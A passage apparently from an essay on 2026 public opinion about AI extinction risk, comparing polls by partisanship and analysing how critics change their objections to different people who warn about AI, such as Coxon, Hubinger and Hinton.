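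Two pollsters repeated questions they had asked before. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Because that question was about daily life, it might not have picked up a new fear of extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that the share of liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42 to 61 per cent between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44.

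Those figures span three years, so the rise among liberals may have happened long before September. They show that conservatives were no more concerned than in 2023, despite everything insiders had said in between. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from a poll taken on 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, against 29 per cent of Republicans. As in the experiments on scientists, the audience's politics seems to matter a great deal. Polls differed on how much people wanted to restrict AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow it but not stop it, yet in Politico's poll 48 per cent favoured a pause, against 31 per cent who wanted development to continue. Given four options by Quinnipiac, 30 per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone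 could evaluate their safety. By 8 October, 64 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

Quinnipiac's results are also evidence against the idea that a warning fails when people distrust the messenger. It found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. At least 47 per cent must therefore have been in both groups (74 + 73 − 100). They did not need to trust Altman or Amodei to fear what their companies were building, and distrust may have added to the fear. In the same poll, 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

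### A new objection for each messenger

Coxon and Hubinger are an unusually close pair for the paired-messenger test, since they made much the same claim, a day apart, to the same audience. Coxon had quit and given up money, and critics called him junior. Hubinger was senior and still employed, and critics suspected a sales pitch. The objection changed to fit each messenger's weakness, as it has over the years. Critics could object that Yudkowsky had no degree, that Hinton, despite his Nobel prize, strays into the study of consciousness, and that the chief executives have shares to sell.

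If critics were rejecting the warning because of one trait of the messenger, removing that trait should have won some of them over, but there is little sign that it did. This suggests that many of them rejected the message first and objected to the messenger afterward.

A more innocent explanation is that the objections mostly come from different people. Lennard distrusts billionaires, Ball distrusts forecasts, and the accounts Johnston describes distrust the left. Enough critics will produce a fitting complaint about anyone, even if no single critic changes their objection. Ball comes closest to doing so, since he faulted Coxon for being too junior and Hinton for straying outside his field, but his demand for the reasoning behind the numbers applied to both. Nobody has counted the objections systematically, so the evidence for the pattern comes from the critics who happened to publish.

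Some critics did not change their objection. Pinker doubted such scenarios in a 2018 book, and his complaint about chains of doubtful assumptions dates from March 2023, before Hinton left Google. That complaint was much the same after Coxon and Hubinger.

The change of messenger also had some effect on people who were not already critics. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants researchers to stop building such systems, argued that quitting a laboratory while raising the alarm "obviously works". His article *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) answered Alexander's worry that too many people were pressing for one strategy, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The 110 million views are good evidence that quitting this way draws attention, but one resignation by a 27-year-old did not make the companies stop, and Hubinger, who agreed with every word about the danger,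 stayed in his job.
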